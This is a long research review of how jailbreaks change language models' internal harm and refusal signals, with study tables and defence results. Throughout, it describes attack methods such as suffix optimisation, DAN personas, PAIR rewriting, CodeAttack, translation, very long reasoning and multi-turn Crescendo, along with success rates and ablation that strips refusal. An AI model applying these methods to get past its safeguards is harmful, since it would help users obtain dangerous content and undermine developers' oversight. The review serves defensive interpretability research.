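The hidden-state signal that a request is harmful nearly always remains when an optimised suffix is added. With jailbreak templates, it remains on both Llama models but only about half the time on Qwen2. The persuasion results are more mixed than the researchers' summary suggests, since Llama 3 and Qwen2 still represented most persuasive prompts as harmful.

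In the first row, over 40% of the harmful requests that the two newer models answered without a jailbreak had negative harm scores. This casts doubt on the idea that models generally register harm correctly. Either these models often fail to do so, or the detector's reference prompts don't cover the harms in question.

The table also lacks a control set of harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks. If a persona template moved every request to the harmful side, a figure of 100% would not be evidence about the request itself. Latent Guard correctly passed 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, so it doesn't label everything harmful, but those requests had no jailbreak around them.

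#### Latent Guard as a detector

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught at most 18% of the persuasive jailbreaks, far fewer than Latent Guard did. It did better on Qwen2's template jailbreaks, catching 91.4%.

Latent Guard did worse on unfamiliar data. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the versions based on Llama 3 and Qwen2 caught between 20% and 53% of the unsafe texts, depending on the category. Adding a few similar examples to the harmful centre, such as 50 for sexual content, raised this to between 83% and 96%. The models' hidden states evidently contained the relevant information, but the original centre was in the wrong place to detect it. Persuasive jailbreaks are also unlike the short commands used to compute that centre, so Latent Guard may have missed some of them for the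 same reason.

The researchers also trained models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed. The harm signal survived the loss of refusal, although training, rather than a jailbreak prompt, caused that loss.

### Did Ball and colleagues measure harm or refusal?

Ball and colleagues say their harmfulness vector comes from the last token of the instruction, which they say corresponds to the "end of instruction" tag, part of the chat template. If Zhao and colleagues are right about the template tokens, the vector may mostly measure refusal. The lower similarity under jailbreaks would then show only that the refusal signal was weak in prompts the model answered.

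Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism of other studies. They argue that jailbroken and harmless prompts may have similar hidden states at the end of the template simply because the model answers both.

Ball and colleagues caused refusals by adding their vector, but this doesn't show whether the vector represents harm, because adding either of Zhao and colleagues' two directions also causes refusals. Running the reply-inversion task with Ball and colleagues' vector would be more informative. If the vector represents harm, adding it should make the model say that a harmless request could cause harm.

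Ball and colleagues anticipated the problem because Arditi and colleagues had already linked the same tag to refusal. They repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over all the prompt's tokens, and the fall was weaker on most models. This is consistent with refusal causing part of the original fall, but the average also includes many tokens that have little to do with harm, which alone could weaken the result. Their study is better evidence that jailbreaks weaken refusal than that they hide the harm from the model.

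Some researchers still treat the harmfulness and refusal signals as one. The defence in *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) projects hidden states onto the refusal direction and uses the result as a harmfulness score. A jailbreak that weakens only the refusal signal would lower this score even if the harmfulness signal stayed at full strength.

### Three patterns on Llama 3.1

*HARC* uses the same two-position method on Llama 3.1 8B, with directions computed from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 ordinary chat prompts, and reports three patterns for successful jailbreaks. The persona prompt, DAN, lowers only the refusal signal. PAIR lowers only the harm signal, pushing it below zero. The code disguise, CodeAttack, lowers both.

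The two-position account does not easily explain the PAIR pattern. An active refusal signal at the template end should have made the model refuse, but these prompts succeeded. The PAIR result also contradicts the researchers' own claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. PAIR may leave enough of the refusal signal to show up in the average but too little to cause a refusal.

PAIR's harm signal is negative, meaning that its rewritten requests look less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts. The researchers suggest that PAIR's wording resembles educational or safety-related questions. However, the effect is among the strongest in layers 0 to 4, before the model has done much processing, so some of it probably comes from surface wording or from the particular token at the end of the prompt.

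The patterns are less distinct on Qwen 2.5 7B. DAN and PAIR prompts keep moderate to high values on both directions, and DAN prompts are closer to plain harmful requests than PAIR prompts are. Only CodeAttack clearly behaves as it does on Llama, where its prompts also overlap with harmless ones.

The researchers also trained the models to activate both signals together on harmful requests. If an attack leaves one signal active, this training should help that signal restore the other, but it should help little if both are missing. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, while CodeAttack's fell only from 35% to 29%. The CodeAttack result fits the explanation. The PAIR result is weaker evidence, because ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered PAIR's success rate to 5%.

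### Does the harm signal return during the reply?

A model that doesn't detect the harm in a prompt might still detect it in its own answer. To test this, *HARC* computed a second harmfulness direction from the difference between the first 32 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. It obtained the harmful replies by ablating the refusal direction while the model processed plain harmful requests.

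On this direction, replies to DAN and PAIR prompts scored about as high as other harmful replies, even though the PAIR prompts had looked harmless before the replies began. Replies to CodeAttack scored lower but differed from harmless replies. The evidence for CodeAttack is less consistent because the researchers elsewhere describe its replies as clustering with harmless ones.

The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content while generating it. But the direction comes from comparing text about dangerous subjects with ordinary chat, so a reply could score high because of its subject alone. Harmless replies on the same dangerous subjects would be a better comparison. The researchers also measured each kind of prompt at the reply token where its signal peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they are over the whole reply.

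Prefill attacks give a cleaner example of a model that detects harm and answers anyway. They only force the opening words of the reply, so the prompt's hidden states, and any harm signal in them, are the same as without the attack.

When Kwon added the harm direction during such attacks, the refusal rate only partly recovered. But many of the remaining replies were harmless deflections, so the refusal rate understates the effect of adding the direction.

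### Attention heads that stay active under attack

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, from June 2026, looks in individual attention heads for signals of harm that survive a jailbreak. The researchers started with about 10,000 attacked prompts and kept those where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken one. This left 378 pairs on Llama 2 7B and 176 on Llama 3 8B. The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

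Each attention head's contribution to the refusal direction was measured on harmless, harmful and jailbroken prompts. On Llama 3 8B, 21 heads contributed less during successful attacks and 17 contributed more. Another 80 contributed differently on harmful and harmless prompts, and their contributions changed little under attack. The weakened heads were mostly in the first four layers, and the strengthened ones were mostly in the middle layers.

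The weakened heads affect refusal. Pushing the output of eight of them against refusal made Llama 3 answer 95% of the harmful requests it normally refused, and Llama 2 answer 82%. Doing the same to about 20 random heads made Llama 3 answer only 4% and Llama 2 only 10%.

The evidence that the strengthened heads preserve a harm signal is less convincing. During successful attacks, the average activity of heads in the middle layers was 56% of its normal level for harmful requests on Llama 2, and 72% on Llama 3. This average uses absolute values, so it counts activity against refusal as well as activity in favour of it. The researchers also measured everything along the refusal direction, so they can show that part of the refusal signal survives, but not that Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal does.

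The strengthened heads also get most of their extra activity from the jailbreak's own wording. On the tokens of the original request, they respond about as weakly as the other group of heads. They may therefore be detecting something typical of jailbreaks rather than the harm in the request. Testing harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks would help separate these explanations.

The researchers' detector gives better evidence that information about harm remains in the model. It combines signals from many parts of the model that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and its test sets contain equal numbers of each. The researchers scored it with macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight and is 1 for a perfect detector. On a collection of attacks called SALAD-Bench, the detector scored 0.98, while treating a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's refusals as the verdict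 scored 0.27.

On Llama 2 7B, however, the detector did slightly worse than the model's own refusals on two of the three attack collections.

### Which jailbreaks hide the harm?

Optimised suffixes mostly leave the model's harm signal intact. The signal survived at least 91% of successful suffix attacks on each of the three models Zhao and colleagues tested, and the Vicuna result from 2023 agrees. This is also plausible because a suffix doesn't change the hidden states of the request's tokens, so the template tokens can still attend to any sign of harm there. It fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that suffixes work by dominating what the template tokens take in.

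Persona prompts appear to work similarly on Llama models, where they weaken refusal but leave the harm signal active. The evidence on Qwen is mixed. A persona prompt usually comes before the request, so it can also change how the model represents the request.

Persuasion and rewriting are more likely to hide the harm, but they don't always. A low harm score may be partly correct for these attacks, because the rewritten request can be milder than the original. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a request for a plan to hack a government database becomes an exercise in imagining a breach to improve defences. Researchers would need to rate the harmfulness of the rewritten prompts to know how much of the fall in the harm signal is the model's error.

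CodeAttack is the clearest case of hidden harm, since its prompts resemble harmless ones in both models that *HARC* examines in detail. It also fits what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation, in which safety training doesn't cover the format of the request. Suffixes and persona prompts fit their other explanation better, because the model registers the harm but something else in the prompt keeps it from refusing.

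## Which models have been studied, and do the findings carry over to others?

Most measurements of how jailbreaks shift hidden states come from chat models whose weights are public. Nearly all of these models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most date from 2023 and 2024. Newer work covers models that take images and models that reason before replying. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 languages, and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines jailbreaks spread over a whole conversation. Researchers have also found refusal directions in reasoning models and in languages other than English, but few of these studies measure how jailbreaks affect those directions.

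| Study | Main models | Models released | Jailbreaks | Where hidden states were read | Intervention on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models, 1.8–72B | 2023–24 | one optimised suffix, on Qwen 1.8B only | best layer for each model, closing template tokens | yes, on plain requests |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Vicuna 7B | 2023–24 | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR | top layer, last token | no |
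| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | 2023–24 | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, handwritten prompts | every layer | yes |
| Ball and colleagues | seven chat models, 3–14B | 2023–24 | 26 types, plus a newer combination | near the middle, end of the instruction | yes |
| Gao and colleagues | Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B | 2023 | seven attacks | every layer, last token | yes |
| Kirch and colleagues | five chat models, 3–8B | 2024 | 35 attacks | middle layer and average of all layers, last token | yes, on plain requests |
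| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 2024 | optimised suffixes | every layer, template tokens | yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B | 2023–24 | suffixes, persuasion, templates | every layer, instruction end and template end | yes, on plain requests |
| *HARC* | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | persona prompt, PAIR, CodeAttack | several layers, instruction end and template end | training |
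| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | translation | best layer for each model, closing template tokens | yes |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and a hardened version | 2024 | gradual conversation | layers 31 and 20, tokens of the reply | blocked attention |
| *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* | Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | very long reasoning | every layer, last input token | yes |
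| *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* | six vision-language models, 7–19B | 2023–25 | images | every layer, last token | yes |

Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on plain requests, but measured a jailbreak's effect only on the smallest model. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) nevertheless credits them with showing that optimised suffixes in general work by suppressing the refusal direction.

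Small models are still common in studies from 2026. *TERM* (2026) compares hidden states with a refusal direction on Llama 3.1 8B, and *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) begins with a case study on a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Small models need little compute, and using the same few models makes results easier to compare.

But results can differ even between models of similar size, as the exceptions for Gemma 7B and MPT 7B show. *TrajGuard* (2026) finds another difference by tracking hidden states while the model writes its reply. The hidden states for jailbreak prompts often start among those for harmless prompts, then drift towards the harmful region. This drift happens almost at once on Vicuna 7B but takes more than 37 tokens on Llama 2 7B.

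### Why can't outsiders repeat this on closed models?

Researchers need access to a model's hidden states to measure a shift in them or to steer the model. Companies that sell access to closed models normally return only text, sometimes with token probabilities. Outsiders can therefore test whether a jailbreak works on a closed model, but they can't measure what it does to the hidden states.

The jailbreak in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* succeeded on 94% to 100% of 100 harmful requests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4 Mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers explain this success with hidden-state measurements they made on open models. The explanation may also hold for these closed models, but the success rates alone aren't enough to confirm it.

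Developers can examine the hidden states of their own models, but company researchers also study other developers' open models. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, studied Meta's Llama 3 8B.

For researchers who can't examine a closed model's hidden states, the best substitute may be an open model from the same developer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for its closed model o3. The similar training makes it more plausible that the two models refuse by similar mechanisms, but researchers outside OpenAI can't check this.

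### Models that take images

Adding an image to a harmful request can make a vision-language model answer it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, even a blank image raised the success rate on one collection of requests by about 28%. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, from March 2026, measures what the image does to the hidden state. If $h(I,T)$ is the hidden state for text $T$ with image $I$, and $h(T)$ is the hidden state for the text alone, the shift is

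$$\Delta = h(I,T) - h(T)$$

The request is worded the same in both, so this comparison avoids the wording differences that complicate measurements of persona prompts or persuasion.

The shift still contains much that has nothing to do with refusal. A photograph of a person at a laptop has to change the hidden state, or the model couldn't describe the person or the laptop. To isolate the relevant part, the researchers define a jailbreak direction from the centre of refused inputs to the centre of jailbroken ones, and project the shift onto it:

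$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jailbroken}} - \mu_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jailbroken}} - \mu_{\text{refused}} \rVert}, \qquad s = \Delta \cdot d$$

The researchers computed the axis at each layer between the centres of 50 jailbroken and 50 refused examples. All the examples were harmful requests with images, so this axis differs from the usual one between harmful and harmless prompts.

In the middle and later layers, the cosine between the shift and this direction tended to be above 0.3 for jailbroken inputs and below 0.1 for harmless ones. Even at 0.3, most of the shift lies outside this direction, so much of it could reflect ordinary image content.

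#### Removing the jailbreak component

The defence acts just before the model produces its first word. If the cosine is above 0.2, it subtracts the component of the shift along the jailbreak direction:

$$\hat{h} = h(I,T) - s\,d$$

This returns the hidden state's projection on $d$ to its value for the text alone, without changing the rest of the image's effect. Like the restoration experiment by Yu and colleagues, it undoes only the change that was measured.

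The researchers tested it on three collections of explicitly harmful requests: HADES (750 texts), MM-SafetyBench (1,680) and RedTeam2K (2,000). They paired each text with a related generated picture, an image of its harmful keywords, and a combination of the two. The table gives attack success rates with the combined images, before and after the defence. A reply counted as a success if at least two of three methods (a phrase search and two judge models) classed it as harmful.

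| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 81.4% → 11.7% | 49.8% → 21.9% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% → 2.1% | 73.1% → 5.1% | 39.2% → 9.1% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% → 6.1% | 73.1% → 5.7% | 43.6% → 9.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9% → 2.8% | 20.6% → 3.7% | 20.5% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% → 2.0% | 17.4% → 4.3% | 13.8% → 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% → 0.9% | 6.0% → 2.9% | 7.0% → 3.1% |

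Removing a component of the same size along a random direction left LLaVA's HADES rate at 84.2%, so the choice of direction matters. The defence also worked on requests whose harm was only in the image, though less well on LLaVA, where the HADES rate fell from 67.0% to 35.3%. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence succeeded on at most 14 of 100 examples. The images rarely worked on Qwen3-VL even without the defence, so results from the oldest models exaggerate how vulnerable newer models are to these images.

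With the defence, LLaVA's scores stayed the same on two tests of ordinary image understanding and fell by half a point on a third. A rival defence that subtracts the whole shift caused by a blank image cut one of these scores from 1,755 to 680, which suggests that the whole shift includes much of what the model uses to understand images. None of the three tests focuses on harmless requests that look harmful, so wrongful refusals may have increased.

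The researchers conclude that these models recognise the harm but fail to refuse. They point out that jailbroken, refused and harmless inputs form separate groups in the hidden states, and that many jailbroken replies contain warnings. But the harmless and harmful inputs came from different collections, which may explain some of the separation between them. The researchers identified warnings using a list of phrases that includes "please note that", which can introduce any kind of remark. The intervention is better evidence that the direction affects refusal than that the model has recognised the harm.

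### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply. The template-end position, where researchers measure the hidden state, comes before this reasoning, and the reasoning may still change whether the model refuses.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how much the chain of thought determines refusal in four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They sampled five chains of thought for each of 2,446 prompts and five replies for each chain, then scored each reply's compliance from 0 to 1. On a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.212 across all replies to a prompt, but 0.108 among replies that followed the same chain. On GPT-OSS-20B, the corresponding figures were 0.045 and 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether that model refused.

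They also computed one refusal direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. The two were generally not very similar. The models originally refused between 30% and 93% of 487 test prompts, and ablating either direction lowered this to between 0.4% and 10%. Results were less consistent on 24 prompts that all four models always refused. Average compliance on these after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and direction. Ablation typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5–30% in relative terms, a larger drop than Arditi and colleagues found on most tests of ordinary chat models.

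In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the hidden states from that of the written reasoning on the same DeepSeek-trained Llama model. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning preserved 48% of this last effect after the steering stopped, so the text itself can maintain part of the effect.

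Neither experiment used jailbreak prompts, but *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* tested a jailbreak that makes the model reason at length about something harmless. The researchers first checked that a refusal direction controls refusal in Qwen3-14B. Ablating it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. They then varied the length of the harmless reasoning from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the projection on the refusal direction fell for harmful requests, especially in late layers, but changed little for harmless ones.

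But longer reasoning doesn't always make a model easier to jailbreak. On 50 requests to GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort.

The refusal signal can also disappear more suddenly. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track refusal through the reasoning of several models. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped at the last few tokens before the reply. Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models showed little or no drop. Closing template tokens again seem to matter in the poorly aligned models, this time at the end of the reasoning.

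#### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward blocks into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts still add their outputs to one hidden state, so researchers can measure it in the usual ways.

GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed one direction from the outputs of all its experts. Refusals fell from 93.4% to 3.5% when the direction was derived from the chain of thought. Using a direction derived from the end of the prompt also damaged the model, which never finished 40% of its attempts on the 24 hardest prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports that the refusal signal weakens with longer reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B much as it does in Qwen3-14B. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) focuses on steering in such models.

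### Languages other than English

Wang and colleagues translated 572 harmful prompts from English into 13 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B answered a smaller share in most languages, but it answered 56.6% in Yoruba.

Ablating the refusal direction computed from English prompts greatly increased compliance in the other languages, and directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. The directions were also roughly parallel. This extends the finding of Arditi and colleagues beyond English, but it does not explain why translation gets past refusal.

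Wang and colleagues report that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. On Llama 3.1 8B the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. The model refused nearly all the German prompts but answered most of the Yoruba ones, so poor separation can't fully explain why models fail to refuse. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Yoruba also had a higher score than German but fewer refusals. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though they lie close to the harmless ones.

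In Wang and colleagues' PCA maps, prompts that got past refusal lie between the harmful and harmless groups, much like the successful jailbreaks on Lin and colleagues' maps. Wang and colleagues computed the average difference in hidden states between harmful prompts that the model answered and those it refused. Adding this vector made the model answer 20–70% of previously refused prompts, and subtracting it restored nearly all the refusals.

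### Jailbreaks spread over a conversation

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied Crescendo, a jailbreak that begins with innocent questions and moves towards a harmful one over several turns. They used Llama 3 8B and a version of it that other researchers had trained to disrupt its own hidden states when it produces harmful text. In automated tests, Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time on the retrained version. The researchers who trained that version had reported an average of 3.8% for single-message attacks.

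For the hidden-state analysis, the researchers took five successful conversations and kept the final harmful reply fixed. They varied how many of the preceding turns the model received and recorded the hidden states of the reply's tokens. As the number of turns grew, a probe trained on single exchanges classified fewer of these tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came from adding just one earlier exchange.

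The reply's wording stayed the same, so the drop in the probe's reading must come from the context. But five conversations are a small sample, and the researchers don't describe a control that put an unrelated, harmless conversation before the same reply. Any friendly conversation might lower the reading, particularly since the probe wasn't trained on conversations with several turns.

Putting the whole conversation into a single user message gave nearly identical readings, so the effect seems to come from the content of the earlier turns and to hardly depend on whether the template marks the replies in them as the model's own.

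## How much does the shift tell us about whether a model will refuse?

Hidden states often shift when a jailbreak prompt keeps a model from refusing, and changing one component of the hidden state can make the model refuse again. Researchers can also use hidden states to predict which jailbreaks will succeed, at least on prompts similar to those used to train the predictor. But the average shift doesn't determine how often a model refuses, and several common methods can make the link between the shift and refusal look stronger than it is.

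### Accompanying, predicting and causing

The shift accompanies a model's failure to refuse if successful jailbreaks, on average, move the hidden state in a typical direction. Arditi and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Ball and colleagues all established this by comparing averages.

It is harder to predict from the hidden state alone, before the reply begins, which prompts the model will answer. A test of this must include failed jailbreaks as well as successful ones, and prompts that weren't used to find the direction. The evidence is mixed. Probes often do poorly on new attacks, jailbreaks that more strongly suppress the model's internal representation of harmfulness don't reliably succeed more often, and no single threshold on Lin and colleagues' map fits all attacks.

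If undoing only the shift makes the model refuse, then the shift causes the failure to refuse. In the closest test of this, Yu and colleagues returned the refusal signal to the level it usually has for harmful requests and left the rest of the shift in place.

The shift can cause a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse and still be a poor predictor of which requests it answers. If a jailbreak lowered the refusal signal by exactly 5 units on every request, undoing the shift might restore many refusals, but the size of the shift would be the same whether the model answered or refused. A probe can also predict a jailbreak's success without detecting its cause, since the probe may rely on something that only correlates with success, such as the length of the prompt.

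### Predicting success from 300 examples

Some of the highest prediction scores come from *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, August 2026), which kept each jailbreak fixed and changed only the system prompt. The prompts were five ordinary personality descriptions, such as agreeable or conscientious. On Llama 2 7B, a machine-optimised suffix attack succeeded 2% of the time by default and 58% of the time with the conscientious personality. On Llama 3.1 8B, the agreeable personality lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 54% to 2%. No personality got any of the seven models to answer a harmful request without a jailbreak.

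The researchers ran 50 jailbroken requests on Llama 2 13B under the default condition and each of the five personalities, which gave 300 examples. They then trained a logistic regression probe to predict from the last input token's hidden state whether the jailbreak would succeed. The probe's AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.976 at the three layers tested.

The reported success rates imply that 56 of the 300 attempts succeeded and 244 failed. An AUROC of 0.976 means that if every success is paired with every failure, the success gets the higher score in about 97.6% of the pairs. It doesn't give the probability that a particular attempt will succeed, or determine where to set a threshold. A threshold that wrongly flagged only 10% of the failures would still raise about 24 false alarms, alongside at most 56 correct ones.

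#### Did the researchers test new requests and attacks?

Park and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. They balanced the folds by outcome, but they don't report keeping all six versions of a request in the same fold. If they didn't keep them together, the training data usually included each test request with the same jailbreak but a different system prompt. A jailbreak that succeeds with one system prompt is probably more likely to succeed with another, so the probe could score well partly by recognising requests from its training data.

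This is more plausible because the probe already reached 0.971 at layer 4, where the model had done little processing of the prompt. A layer that early certainly contains information about which words the prompt uses, but it may or may not contain information relevant to refusal.

The researchers tested the probe on new system prompts, using 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, such as an English tutor and a philosophy tutor. The AUROC fell to 0.890, while a probe trained on the role descriptions themselves reached 0.943. The researchers suggest that each probe may have learned wording typical of the prompts it was trained on. All of these tests used the same suffix attack, so they don't show how well the probes would work on other kinds of jailbreak.

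Across personalities, the average position along the probe's direction also had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rate, though this is based on at most six points, one for each condition. Park and colleagues call the direction "refusal-related", but they obtained it by separating successful from failed jailbreaks, and they say their results don't establish a causal role for it.

### Why doesn't an average shift determine the refusal rate?

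Suppose a model gives each request a score and refuses whenever the score is above 0. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the refusal rate is

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table compares three invented jailbreaks applied to the same set of requests.

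| Prompts | Average shift | Mean score | Standard deviation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | none | 3 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Jailbreak A | −2 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Jailbreak B | −2 | 1 | 3 | 63% |
| Jailbreak C | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% |

Jailbreaks A and B have the same average shift, but the model refuses 84% of the requests with A and only 63% with B, because B's scores vary more. Jailbreak C shifts the score further than either, yet the model still refuses 84% of the requests. A jailbreak vector contains only the average, so researchers can't use it to distinguish A from B. They would also need to report how the individual scores are spread around the average.

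In this example, the score alone determines the outcome, which is the best possible case for prediction. In a real model, other parts of the hidden state and random sampling also affect the reply.

#### One reply says little about degree

Most jailbreak studies generate one reply to each prompt, often with greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token), and score it as refused or not. This discards most of the information about how close the model was to refusing. A greedy reply can start with an answer whether the most likely first word of a refusal has a probability of 1% or 49%.

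When Park and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1 on Llama 2 7B, the default success rate of the suffix attack rose from 2% to 20%. Temperature doesn't affect the hidden states at the template-end position, so the shift was the same at both success rates.

Small changes in wording also affect how often an attack succeeds. With the original description of an agreeable person, the suffix attack succeeded on 3 of 50 requests (6%) on Llama 2 13B. With ten paraphrases of that description, it succeeded on 18.4% on average. Researchers could study the degree of refusal by sampling many replies to each prompt and testing whether the hidden state predicts the share of refusals. Zheng and colleagues trained their refusal probe on such shares in 2024, but for safety prompts rather than jailbreaks.

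### Do probes detect harm or wording?

Even a small difference in length between harmful and harmless prompts can inflate a probe's score. In the data examined in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), harmful prompts averaged 86.0 characters and harmless ones 73.8, and length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.654. A probe that scored 0.70 on these prompts would be only slightly better than length at telling them apart.

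A common check is to shuffle the labels at random and see whether the probe still does well. This can show that something separates the groups, but not what. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length is a better check, because it preserves any difference in length between the groups.

Topic and style are harder to control for. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections they had been trained on, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests from two other collections.

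The researchers ran several tests to find out what the probes had learned:

- A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar collections, so high accuracy there doesn't require any understanding of harm.
- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in a request while keeping its structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these edited requests as harmless.
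- When GPT-4o then reworded the edited requests, the probes recognised 83% to 100% of them as harmless.
- Between 40% and 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process, were false alarms.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on phrasing and trigger words. Their evidence is strong for these probes, but weaker for probes in general. The harmful training prompts came from collections of questions, while the harmless ones were mostly instructions. The unseen harmful requests were also mostly instructions, so a probe that had learned to distinguish questions from instructions would classify nearly all of them as harmless. That could explain why some probes did far worse than guessing. Some of the edited requests were also in odd English, such as "How to make a bread", and rewording them may have made them more natural as well as changing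 their structure.

Probes also scored over 99% on the base versions of three models, which had not yet had instruction and safety training. A high score on familiar prompts therefore isn't evidence that the probe has found something the model learned from refusal training.

When the researchers asked the same models whether each prompt was safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly. The models can evidently distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar, even though these probes couldn't.

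#### Probes trained on more varied prompts

*Prompted to Discriminate* gives a less pessimistic result. It covers 13 collections of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat, and tests probes on each collection after training them on the other 12. A plain probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench. The more varied training data probably helped. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used accuracy, which depends on a threshold, and AUROC doesn't.

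Performance still falls on unfamiliar data. The paper cites an earlier study in which holding out whole collections lowered AUROC by 8 to 16 points compared with ordinary cross-validation.

The researchers also added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and measured the hidden state at the end of that instruction. This raised the HarmBench score from 0.81 to 0.91. On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well on average as "malicious" and "benign", so the researchers don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. The result also shows that a probe's reading of the same request depends on the text that follows it.

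### Text that moves the hidden state for other reasons

To estimate how much of a jailbreak's shift is specific to harmful requests, researchers could subtract the shift that the same text causes in a matched harmless request:

$$\Delta_{\text{specific}} = \big[h(p'_{\text{harmful}}) - h(p_{\text{harmful}})\big] - \big[h(p'_{\text{harmless}}) - h(p_{\text{harmless}})\big]$$

Suppose a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's refusal signal from 9 to 4, and the same jailbreak lowers a harmless request's signal from 1 to −3. The signal drops by 5 for the harmful request and by 4 for the harmless one, so only 1 point of the drop is specific to the harmful request.

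The common part of the shift could still be what defeats refusal. If the model refuses whenever the signal is above 5, it would refuse the harmful request at 8, with only the specific part of the shift, but not at 4, with the full shift. This control therefore can't show whether the shift affects the reply. It does help show what the shift represents, because a large common part would count against the claim that the model now represents this particular request as less harmful.

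The personality descriptions that Park and colleagues used have no harmful purpose, yet they are associated with both a different hidden-state position and a different jailbreak success rate. Such text may do little by itself, however, since the models still refused every plain harmful request.

### Steering beyond the states that prompts produce

Steering can show what would happen if a hidden state changed in a certain way, but real prompts might never cause that change. Suppose plain harmful requests have refusal signals between 7 and 11, and harmless ones between −2 and 2. Adding 9 to a harmless request's signal moves it into the usual range for harmful requests, but adding 9 to a harmful request's signal raises it to between 16 and 20, which prompts don't normally produce.

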